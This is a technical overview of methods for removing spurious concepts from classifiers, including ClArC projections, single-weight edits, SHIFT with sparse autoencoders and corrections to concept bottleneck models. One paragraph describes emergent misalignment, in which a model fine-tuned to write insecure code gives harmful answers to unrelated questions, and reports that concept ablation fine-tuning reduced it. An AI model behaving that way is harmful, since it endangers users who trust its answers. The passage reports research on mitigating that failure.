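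Unlike the squared dot product of Dreyer and colleagues, the cosine ignores the length of the gradient, so the network can't reduce the concept loss just by weakening all its responses. In the collapsed-lung example, halving both weights would cut the squared penalty to a quarter but leave the cosine at 0.99.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on images of digits whose colour always matched the digit in training. They reversed the colours for testing. The original student got 0.1% of the test images right. The concept loss raised accuracy to 27.0% with a vector from the student itself and to 41.8% with one from the teacher. Adding a loss based on explanations of individual images raised it to 50.9%. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 31.0%.

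They also tried a more realistic task, classifying gender from photographs in which the women were young and the men old. On test photographs of old women and young men, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.0%, a small gain on a task where guessing gives about 50%. The best competing method scored 61.3%, and its results varied by more than the 1.7-point difference between the two methods.

The teacher must have learned the concept and must not share the student's bias. When a teacher with the same design as the student was trained on coloured digits, the student's accuracy fell from 40.5% with a 5% link between colour and digit in the teacher's data to 23.2% with a 90% link, which is worse than using no teacher. With a teacher trained only on greyscale digits, the student's accuracy was 23.6%.

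Gupta and colleagues also report that the TCAV score for age fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and they treat lower scores as better. But a score of 0.5 means no consistent influence, so 0.13 may mean that age now pushes most predictions in the opposite direction.

### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change one weight per class in the last layer instead of editing the activations. They treat the spurious feature as a class of its own. For Waterbirds, they copy the network and retrain only the copy's last layer to tell water backgrounds from land backgrounds. They then look for the connection that contributes most to recognising the background and as little as possible to anything else, and change the corresponding weight in the original network.

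If w is the list of weights for a class and wⱼ is the chosen weight, its full replacement is

wⱼ′ = −(‖w‖² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ

This makes the surface that the weights define perpendicular to its original position. For the weights (2, 1), the first weight becomes −(5 − 4 + 1) / 2 = −1. The original score, y = 2a₁ + a₂ + b, is a plane with normal (2, 1, −1). The new plane has normal (−1, 1, −1), and the dot product of the two normals is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, so the planes are perpendicular.

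Such a large change usually overcorrects, so the method moves the weight only a fraction r of the way, to r wⱼ′ + (1 − r) wⱼ. With r at 13%, the best setting for Waterbirds, the weight in the example would fall from 2 to 1.61. At r = 2/3 it would be zero, which has the same effect as projecting out that one activation with z = 0. At higher values of r, the feature would count against the class.

These are the worst-group accuracies Hakemi and colleagues report. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs. In the training images, the dogs appear with benches and bikes, and the cats appear with sofas and beds.

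| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 75.3% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
| **Group DRO** | 91.4% | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| **Deep Feature Reweighting** | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| **Single-weight edit** | 93.2% | 84.9% | 78.3% |

The results are impressive for so small an edit, and they support Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that ordinary training often learns the relevant features but gives them too little weight. But Hakemi and colleagues choose r by checking when the worst group improves and when a different group becomes the worst. This requires knowing the groups, even though they say the method works without group labels.

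Training the copy also requires examples labelled for the spurious feature. For CelebA, the team used the gender labels of 202,599 images. The training set has only 162,770 images, so the copy probably learned from test images too, although not from their hair-colour labels.

Editing a single weight also works only if that connection mostly serves one feature. The researchers took a network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even and tried to make it forget one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, probably because a 3 shares most of its shape with an 8.

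### Finding artifacts in medical images

All the ClArC repairs need examples of the artifact, and in medicine an expert usually has to find them. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use v itself to speed up this work. They start with a few images that an automatic search has flagged, compute a first version of v, and give every other image the score

s(x) = vᵀa(x)

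An expert checks the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels. The team then recomputes v from the corrected labels and repeats the process. This makes the search more efficient, but if the first examples share something besides the artifact, the highest-scoring images may share it too. The expert therefore has to check whether each image contains the artifact and what else the images have in common.

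The same vector can show where an artifact is in an image. Each activation's share of the score s(x) is its value times its entry in v, and layer-wise relevance propagation traces these shares back to the pixels. The resulting heatmap can mark a ruler, a band-aid or a pacemaker. A team can use the heatmap to build masks for pixel-level repairs, or to cut out artifacts and paste them onto clean images for testing.

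Pahde and colleagues applied the process to images of skin lesions and the digestive tract, chest X-rays, and recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In both older image networks and vision transformers, a newer design, they found natural and deliberately added artifacts and reduced their influence.

Different artifacts need different treatments. Scanner differences can change the brightness of a whole image, so there is no separate region to mask. A skin marker may cover part of the lesion, so masking it can hide evidence. If the network represents lesion colours along much the same direction as natural variation in skin tone, removing that direction to make it ignore skin tone could make it worse at recognising cancer.

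### When to leave a concept in place

A network with many classes may use a concept legitimately for one class and as a shortcut for another. The timestamps that Dreyer and colleagues studied are irrelevant to whether a photograph shows a tench, but displayed digits are good evidence of a digital clock. When they applied the projective or augmentative version to the timestamps, accuracy fell significantly on clean images of "digital clock" and related classes.

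The gradient penalty can avoid this by acting on a single class. In place of the whole output, it uses only the gradient of the score for class c:

λ (∇g_c(a(x)) · v)²

With c set to "tench", the network learned to ignore timestamps for that class and kept its accuracy on the related classes. Applying the penalty to all classes lowered accuracy on the related ones, as the other two versions had.

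The same problem can arise when removing one concept also weakens another. Bareeva and colleagues describe a horse classifier that relies on hurdles, which often have stripes. Removing the hurdle direction could weaken the network's representation of stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses. The reactive method could correct the activations only when the network predicts "horse".

To check for such conflicts before a repair, Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to ordinary photographs and noted which class scores rose sharply. Someone who knows the task can then decide whether the concept is legitimate evidence for each of those classes. For example, if a chest X-ray model also had to report misplaced tubes, this check would probably show that drains matter for that label too, and removing the drain concept for every label would be a mistake.

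Even for a single class, complete removal may not be the best choice. Hakemi and colleagues point out that a bird photographed over the sea is more likely to be a seagull, so a network that makes some use of the background may do better on typical photographs. How much influence to leave depends on whether the correlation will hold where people use the model and on which errors matter most. For a detector meant to find untreated collapsed lungs, there is little reason to leave the drain any influence.

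## Switching off features found by sparse autoencoders

The ClArC repairs all start from a labelled direction, so someone has to suspect a concept and collect examples with and without it. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features without needing labels. A person or a program then judges which features are irrelevant to the task and sets those to zero.

### Zeroing a feature

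If uⱼ is the value of feature j and wⱼ is its direction, switching off a set S of features changes the activations a to

a′ = a − Σ_{j in S} uⱼwⱼ

This edit keeps the reconstruction error, the part of a that the features fail to reproduce. It changes only inputs on which one of the chosen features is active, whereas a projection changes almost every input. In the collapsed-lung example, projecting out a slightly wrong drain direction, (0.6, 0.8), made the detector miss both collapsed lungs. Suppose an autoencoder has a drain feature with that direction and a lung-edge feature with direction (1, 0). It would decompose the treated collapse, (2, 1), into 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.25 × (1, 0). Zeroing the drain feature leaves (1.25, 0), which scores 1.25, still above the threshold of 1. The untreated collapse, (2, 0), does not activate the drain feature, so its score stays at 2.

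This only works if the feature really is zero when there is no drain. Real features are often less tidy.

### The SHIFT experiment

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced this repair as SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). It needs a classifier built on a language model, and autoencoders for several parts of that model. There are four steps:

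1. Estimate which features contribute to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still switched off.

The team tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and reweighting would have had no exceptions to give more weight to. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was linear and sat on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

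The first step returned 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women.

The table shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's profession and gender. A classifier that ignores gender would match the person's gender 50% of the time.

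| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group (profession) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| **Bottleneck of named concepts** | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| **55 neurons off, chosen with labels** | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| **55 features off, chosen with labels** | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| **SHIFT** | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| **SHIFT with retraining** | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
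| **Trained on balanced data** | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns also give the accuracy on each half of the test set, since the four groups are the same size. The original classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT lowered the first figure to 92.5% and raised the second to 84.5%. Retraining then raised them to 95.1% and 91.1%, even though it used the biased data again, because with the gender features off the classifier had to rely more on words about work.

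Choosing features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing them with the gender labels, and better for the worst-performing group. The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to the model's individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

The result is strong, but it comes from one small model and one pair of professions. The researchers had planted the bias themselves, so they knew what to look for when they judged the features. A team investigating an unfamiliar failure would probably find more of the 67 decisions difficult. Marks and colleagues also note that training the autoencoders takes a lot of compute and that nobody can inspect what the autoencoders fail to capture.

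### An automated score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, turned SHIFT into an automatic test. A program trains one classifier on biased data and another to predict the spurious label, such as gender. It then switches off the k features that contribute most to the second classifier and checks how much the first one improves on balanced data:

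score = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means the ablation recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and 0 means it recovers none (*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, 2026). The original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86.

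Automated ablations have scored much lower. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested a public autoencoder with about 65,000 features for the language model Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoder scored 0.174 with 10 features switched off and 0.351 with 500. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) used Pythia-70M and the biographies again, with 20 features switched off. Scores across four pairs of professions and three kinds of autoencoder ranged from 0.003 to 0.066, reaching 0.066 for professors and nurses, the pair in the SHIFT experiment.

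These numbers are not directly comparable with 0.86. Marks and colleagues switched off more features, took them from several parts of the model, and started from the features the biased classifier used. The automated test also relies on gender labels, which SHIFT does not need. It therefore measures how well an autoencoder isolates a known concept, and gives little evidence about whether a person could discover an unknown one.

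Chanin argues that the score does not reliably measure autoencoder quality. In synthetic data where the true features were known, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders when the test switched off 10 features. When it switched off 500, better dictionaries tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). A likely reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one feature for the spurious concept, so the other 9 or 499 features switched off represent something else, possibly the profession.

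Chanin recommends against using the score to compare autoencoders. The score still measures how much of a particular classifier's bias a particular ablation removed, and the low values are discouraging because they mean the ablations removed little of it.

### Why an ablation can be incomplete

Zeroing removes a concept completely only if the chosen features include every feature that represents it, and larger dictionaries often split a concept into several narrower features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that female-associated words raise the "nurse" score of a female professor's biography by 4: 2 from pronouns, 1 from first names, 0.6 from words about family and 0.4 from titles. The description of her work lowers the score by 0.8, and any score above zero means "nurse". Zeroing only the features for pronouns and first names would leave a score of 0.2, so the classifier would still label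 her a nurse.

Her original score is 3.2. Switching off the pronoun and first-name features removes three quarters of gender's influence, but the score is 0.2 and the prediction is still wrong. The score falls to −0.4 only when the family feature is switched off too. A partial ablation can therefore change the activations a lot while barely improving accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues found signs of splitting when they increased the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. For most designs, the score fell across a range of ablation sizes, so the drop is not fully explained by a fixed number of features being a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together. Its score generally rose with dictionary size on Gemma-2-2B, but it did not outperform other designs on the smaller Pythia-160M.

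Duplicate features cause the same difficulty. Gadgil and colleagues combined eight autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and the combination removed gender less well than a single autoencoder of the same total size. They suspect it contained more than 20 similar gender features, so switching off 20 left the rest active. Training each autoencoder on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct gave the highest average score on all four pairs of professions, but the confidence intervals overlapped those of the single large autoencoder.

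Absorption is a subtler problem. Because every pig is a mammal, an autoencoder can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" in place of "pig" and "mammal". Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%, because other features have absorbed them. A "female" feature could have similar gaps. Someone who checked only the examples that activate it most strongly would see nothing wrong, and the classifier would still be biased on the missed words after the feature was ablated.

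*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which a sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary can mix correlated concepts in one feature. Switching off such a feature removes something useful along with the spurious concept, much as a tilted projection does. Fereidouni and colleagues found less overlap between concepts in larger dictionaries, so a team that chooses a larger one may be trading mixed features for concepts split across several features.

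Finally, part of the concept may be in the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which remains after the features are switched off. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) mapped the features behind a biography classifier on Pythia-70M, first with a general autoencoder and then with one fine-tuned for a specialised domain. Both maps included error terms that affected the prediction but did not belong to any feature.

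### Ablation in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, applied the idea to images. They trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP's image network. They then split the training images by whether the spurious feature was present, and selected the autoencoder features whose average activation was higher by at least a threshold τ on the images that contained it. This selection relies on labels for the spurious feature instead of human judgement. Finally, they set the selected features to zero in one layer at a time.

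The team chose τ on validation data under two rules. The strict rule looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed rule put the worst group first and allowed a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. On CelebA, the task was to classify gender, with blond hair as the spurious feature. These are the worst-group accuracies at the best layer for each rule:

| Dataset | Original | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
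|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| **Waterbirds** | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

The gains under the strict rule are small. The CelebA percentages fit a test set with 180 images in each of four groups, which would mean six more images were classified correctly. This is also the best result across several autoencoders and twelve layers, so it may be partly luck. The relaxed rule gains 16 correct images in the worst group, but a full 4-point loss in each of the other three groups would add about 22 errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on which errors matter more.

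The autoencoders at least did better than the network's own neurons. The same procedure applied to neurons raised worst-group accuracy by at most 1.1 points on CelebA and not at all on Waterbirds.

The method worked better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on a picture to change CLIP's answer. Joseph and colleagues selected features that responded to added text, then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one of these. This second step probably helps when one concept is split across several features. Switching off 495 of the 49,152 features raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. Written text is an easier target than a background, perhaps because it differs so much from the objects CLIP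 has to recognise.

#### Removing concepts from the final embedding

Zhao and colleagues made a similar repair with an embedding method that is not an autoencoder. They split CLIP's image embeddings into 50 directions, used text descriptions to identify the directions that represented backgrounds, and rebuilt the embeddings without them. CLIP then classified the images without any training on the task. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%, and average accuracy rose from 84.8% to 89.6%.

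Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions gave a worst-group accuracy of only 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the backgrounds. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.2% originally, 74.9% with all directions and 75.1% after the removal, so the removal itself contributed almost nothing. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%, but the average recall per class was still only 0.006, so CLIP failed on nearly every species both before and after.

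Even the Waterbirds result is far below the roughly 90% that retraining the last layer can reach. The method is attractive because it needs no group labels and no further training of CLIP.

### Blocking concepts during fine-tuning

The methods above remove a concept that a model already uses. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, try to stop a language model from learning to use one during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. Their method chooses directions for the unwanted concepts and projects them out of the activations during this training.

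The gradient also passes back through the projection, so the signal that reaches earlier layers this way has no component along the unwanted directions. Using those directions cannot reduce the loss, so the model has to fit the data in another way. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), an earlier workshop paper, used features from sparse autoencoders as the unwanted concepts.

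Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut the number of misaligned answers by a factor of ten without reducing performance on the training task. They also report that it can reduce reliance on a spurious cue that appears in every fine-tuning example, as one did in the SHIFT experiment.

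The method does not always work. In the workshop paper, Casademunt and colleagues eliminated the spurious correlation in a gender-bias task, but succeeded in 10 of 16 cases when the model had to answer one multiple-choice question and ignore another. Fine-tuning can also change the layers below the projection, whereas ClArC freezes them, so the concept might move to a direction that the projection does not remove. The concept could also remain if the list of directions is incomplete.

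### The dispute over usefulness

The most thorough challenge to sparse autoencoders is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which used 113 datasets to test whether autoencoder features make it easier to detect a concept in a language model's activations. If the features correspond to concepts, they should help most when labelled data are scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong.

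For each dataset, the team picked the method with the best validation score, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus classifiers trained on autoencoder features. Adding the autoencoder classifiers made test results slightly worse when data was plentiful and balanced, and gave no meaningful improvement when it was scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the autoencoder classifiers also did worse on average when some labels were wrong or the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

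Letting the autoencoder classifiers use every word of a text, instead of only the last one, raised their share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% in a fairer comparison, where the standard methods could also use every word.

One experiment closely resembles SHIFT. On three tasks with changed test inputs, one language model described the eight most informative features and another ranked them by relevance, so that the researchers could drop the least relevant. Dropping features raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the changed inputs, so spurious features were not the main problem.

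The main problem seems to have been that the relevant features were narrower than their descriptions. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the text into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so switching it off would leave the concept of living rooms intact in French.

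Autoencoders did help the team discover a spurious feature that nobody had planted. In a dataset for telling human text from ChatGPT text, an informative feature responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. But an ordinary logistic regression, applied to a large body of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation and would have led to the same discovery.

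Chanin's review of earlier work also cites findings that random features can match trained autoencoders on several tests, and that simple differences between average activations are better than autoencoders for steering a model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reproduced the poor detection results on synthetic data built from known features, so the failures cannot all come from language models representing concepts in some more complicated way.

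Kantamneni and colleagues call their study a single data point, and they list the SHIFT experiment among the few cases where autoencoders helped with a real task. Their main tests also gave every method labels for the concept, and autoencoders have the least to offer when such labels exist. For a team with good labels, a supervised direction is probably the better first choice. The case for an autoencoder is stronger when nobody knows which concept to label, but for repairing classifiers, the evidence still comes largely from one experiment with 67 features.

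Fereidouni and colleagues offer a partial reply: the features may be better than the results suggest, because setting them to zero is too crude. They tried to remove one concept from a language model while preserving others, and compared autoencoder features with the model's own units. With full zeroing, the features did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. With a method that weakens each activation according to how likely it is to come from the unwanted concept, they did better in 38 of 40. If x is the activation and π(x) is that probability, the new value is

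x′ = (1 − π(x)) · x

For example, if an activation of 3 has an 80% probability of coming from the unwanted concept, the method reduces it to 0.6. It leaves unusually high or low activations unchanged, because the probability is hard to estimate there. Reducing activations in this way makes mixed features less of a problem, but estimating the probabilities requires labelled examples of every concept involved, which SHIFT was designed to do without.

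## Correcting concept predictions in a bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from the predicted values of named concepts, so a person can correct it without first looking for a direction or feature in its activations. Replacing a wrong concept value for one input leaves the model unchanged, so it may repeat the mistake on the next similar input. A correction to the weights, the list of concepts or the training labels affects every later input.

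### Correcting one prediction

In a concept intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value, usually with the true one, and the model recomputes the label. If the label predictor is linear, correcting concept i changes a class score by

(cᵢ − ĉᵢ) · wᵢ

where ĉᵢ is the predicted value, cᵢ is the true value and wᵢ is the concept's weight for that class. Suppose a model gives "webbed feet" a value of 0.2 for a duck whose feet are partly under water. The true value is 1 and the weight for "waterbird" is 2.5, so the correction adds (1 − 0.2) × 2.5 = 2.0 to the class score. If the score was −0.5, it becomes 1.5, and the usual formula for two classes turns this into a rise in probability from 38% to 82%.

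How much a correction helps depends on how the model was trained. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that corrections can fail after joint training if the loss gives too little weight to the concepts. A correction then overwrites the extra class information that such a model stores in its concept values. Independent training avoids this problem because the label predictor learns from true concept values, the same kind of input that a correction supplies.

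### Which concept to correct first

Checking every concept takes too long when a model has a hundred of them. A good first choice is a concept that the model is unsure about and that also matters for the label. If ĉ is an accurate probability, the concept is present with probability ĉ, and correcting it moves the score by (1 − ĉ)|w|. Otherwise the score moves by ĉ|w|. The expected size of the change is therefore 2ĉ(1 − ĉ)|w|. Here are three invented concepts:

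| Concept | Predicted value | Weight | Expected change | Change if the concept is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hooked bill** | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Webbed feet** | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| **Long neck** | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 4.95 |

Ranking the concepts by uncertainty alone would put the hooked bill first, and ranking them by weight alone would put the long neck first. Ranking by expected change puts the webbed feet first. It puts the long neck last, even though a mistake there would matter most, so it misses confident errors, as CB-SLICE's score does.

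*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several criteria for choosing which concepts to correct first, using CUB, a set of about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. Correcting individual concepts generally worked better than correcting whole groups, such as all the bill colours, except when the corrections were made in random order. Spreading the corrections unevenly over a batch of images worked at least as well as making the same number on each image.

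The accuracy of the person or program making the corrections also matters. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested this on pictures of two types of fictional robot. A known rule determines a robot's type from its body parts, so the researchers knew every true concept value. They compared a perfect corrector, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that was also right about 80% of the time overall. The table gives the bottleneck model's accuracy after corrections to its uncertain concepts:

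| Corrector | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| **Simulated expert** | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| **Language model** | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

One well-chosen correction gave nearly all of the possible gain. With the simulated expert, further corrections lowered accuracy, probably because some replaced values the model already had right.

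The language model didn't help because its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. It did no better than guessing there. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers about knees, the gains swapped too. A team should therefore measure a corrector's accuracy on the concepts that its model gets wrong, since overall accuracy can hide such a weakness.

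### Storing and reusing corrections

An ordinary intervention helps with one input and is then lost. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, keep corrections in a memory and reuse them on similar inputs. Their concept bottleneck memory model works as follows:

1. When someone corrects an input, store its activations from just before the concept layer, together with the corrected concept values.
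2. For each new input, find the stored mistake with the closest activations.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, apply the stored correction. Otherwise, leave the prediction alone.

The threshold should be as large as possible without lowering accuracy. If it is too small, the model hardly ever uses the memory, and if it is too large, the model copies concept values between inputs that differ.

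The researchers simulated the corrections using true concept labels. For CUB, they stored corrections for the test images and applied them to distorted copies of the same images. In the other two tasks, the concept was a handwritten digit and the label was whether the digit was odd or even. One had few training examples of the digit 9, and the other had misleading colours.

| Task | Original model | With memory | Fine-tuned on the same data | Original, where the memory acted | With memory, where it acted |
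|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distorted birds** | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% | 5.0% | 88.7% |
| **Rare digit** | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 22.5% | 93.7% |
| **Coloured digits** | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% | 20.1% | 85.9% |

The memory repaired most of the mistakes it acted on, but the overall gains imply that it acted on only about 4% to 10% of inputs. Fine-tuning did better on two of the three tasks. The bird task is also unusually favourable to the memory, because the memory contains a near-copy of each distorted image.

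A memory needs no further training, and people can inspect its entries and delete wrong ones. However, a wrong entry can do more damage than a single wrong intervention, because the model applies the entry to every similar input.

The stored mistakes can also help identify new inputs that a person should check. On the coloured digits, closeness to known mistakes detected errors with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the model's own confidence. On the ordinary CUB images, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.85 and 0.84. Steinmann and colleagues then simulated concept corrections on the flagged bird images, choosing the concepts by expected change. Correcting 10 of the 28 concept groups gave about 60% of the possible improvement, and correcting more than 19 added little.

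### Pruning concepts from a bottleneck

A person can correct the model itself by changing how it uses a concept. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) did this with post-hoc bottlenecks, which are added to an already trained network. The label predictor is a sparse linear classifier, so a person can read its weights and set any of them to zero.

Suppose every training picture of a table also shows a dog, and the class "table" has weights of 3 for "dog", 2 for "wood" and 1 for "legs". Pruning "dog" halves the total weight from 6 to 3, so the model may now score other classes higher than "table" even in clear pictures of tables. The researchers also tried rescaling the remaining weights to restore the original total, which here raises "wood" to 4 and "legs" to 2.

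They tested both edits in ten situations like this one, using MetaShift photographs, which also have labels for the other objects they show. When they knew which concept was spurious, pruning raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and rescaling raised it further to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on pictures from the test setting reached 85.9%.

They then asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning researchers or practitioners, to find the spurious concepts in nine situations. The volunteers saw the task and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They didn't know what was wrong with the training data, and they saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average, they pruned 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

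| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| **None** | 62.0% |
| **Random pruning of as many concepts** | 60.4% |
| **Pruning by the volunteers** | 71.9% |
| **Pruning guided by test accuracy** | 74.0% |
| **Fine-tuning on the test setting** | 82.4% |

Every volunteer improved the models on average, and the result for random pruning shows that their choices mattered. But only 8 of the 30 improved the model in all nine situations. The table also covers only the affected class, and pruning could raise accuracy on that class while lowering it on others.

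A bottleneck can also lower accuracy before anyone edits it. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Adding a second classifier that uses the original activations raised it to 68.0%, but this classifier can still use a concept that someone has pruned from the first. In the tests with a known spurious concept, pruning and rescaling increased accuracy by 5.8 points with the second classifier and 9.3 points without it.

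Pruning can also make later interventions less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues removed the weight on the robots' knees, which a developer might reasonably do because knees occur in both types and the model could not detect them. Accuracy without interventions rose, but correcting every concept now added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, because correcting the knee concept no longer had any effect.

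### Deleting concepts and retraining

Removing a shortcut works best when it occupies one concept and the model has learned other useful ones. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) planted a shortcut in medical images. Its model combines related concepts into axes, and the shortcut appeared on one of them. Removing that axis raised accuracy by about 20 points on images where the shortcut was misleading.

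Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, found that removal alone can also make a model worse. Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to guide retraining:

1. A person marks the unwanted concepts, such as "sea" and "forest" for a bird classifier.
2. The model scores every training image for these concepts. The scores take the place of group labels.
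3. A second classifier learns to distinguish the real pairs of scores and class labels from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If η is the probability it gives to "shuffled", the image gets the weight η / (1 − η).
4. The method mixes unwanted concepts into images with low weights, for example by blending bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water. It then retrains the model on the weighted images.

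Shuffling breaks the link between background and bird, so combinations that are rarer in the real data than in the shuffled data get more weight. On Waterbirds, a perfect second classifier would give each waterbird on land a weight of about 14.7 and each waterbird on water about 0.27. The method needs no group labels, but it relies on the model to recognise the backgrounds.

Six people marked concepts in two kinds of bottleneck. PIP-Net uses patches of training images as concepts, and a post-hoc bottleneck uses phrases. These are the average worst-group accuracies:

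| Repair | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| **Removal only** | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| **Removal and ordinary retraining** | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| **Reweighting without mixed images** | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| **CBDebug** | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

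Removing concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but hurt the post-hoc bottlenecks. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because the post-hoc bottlenecks had only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with PIP-Net's 100 to 200, and so had fewer useful ones left.

After ordinary retraining without the concepts "sea", "harbor" and "lake", the top concepts for waterbirds still included other backgrounds, such as "beach" and "water". After CBDebug, all five top concepts described the bird, for example "duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak".

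CBDebug's largest gain in the table was 26 points, for a post-hoc bottleneck that was very weak to begin with. Even after the repair, that model scored 51.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Ordinary training of an unrestricted network has reached 60% to 80% in other studies. When a language model rather than a person marked the concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

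#### Updating a model without full retraining

Retraining a large model after every small correction is expensive. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the result of retraining instead. If someone corrects concept labels in the training data, the new parameters of the concept predictor are approximately

θ_new ≈ θ − H⁻¹ Σ [∇ℓ(x, c_new) − ∇ℓ(x, c_old)]

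where the sum covers the corrected labels, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one label, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The method then updates the label predictor in the same way, because its inputs have changed.

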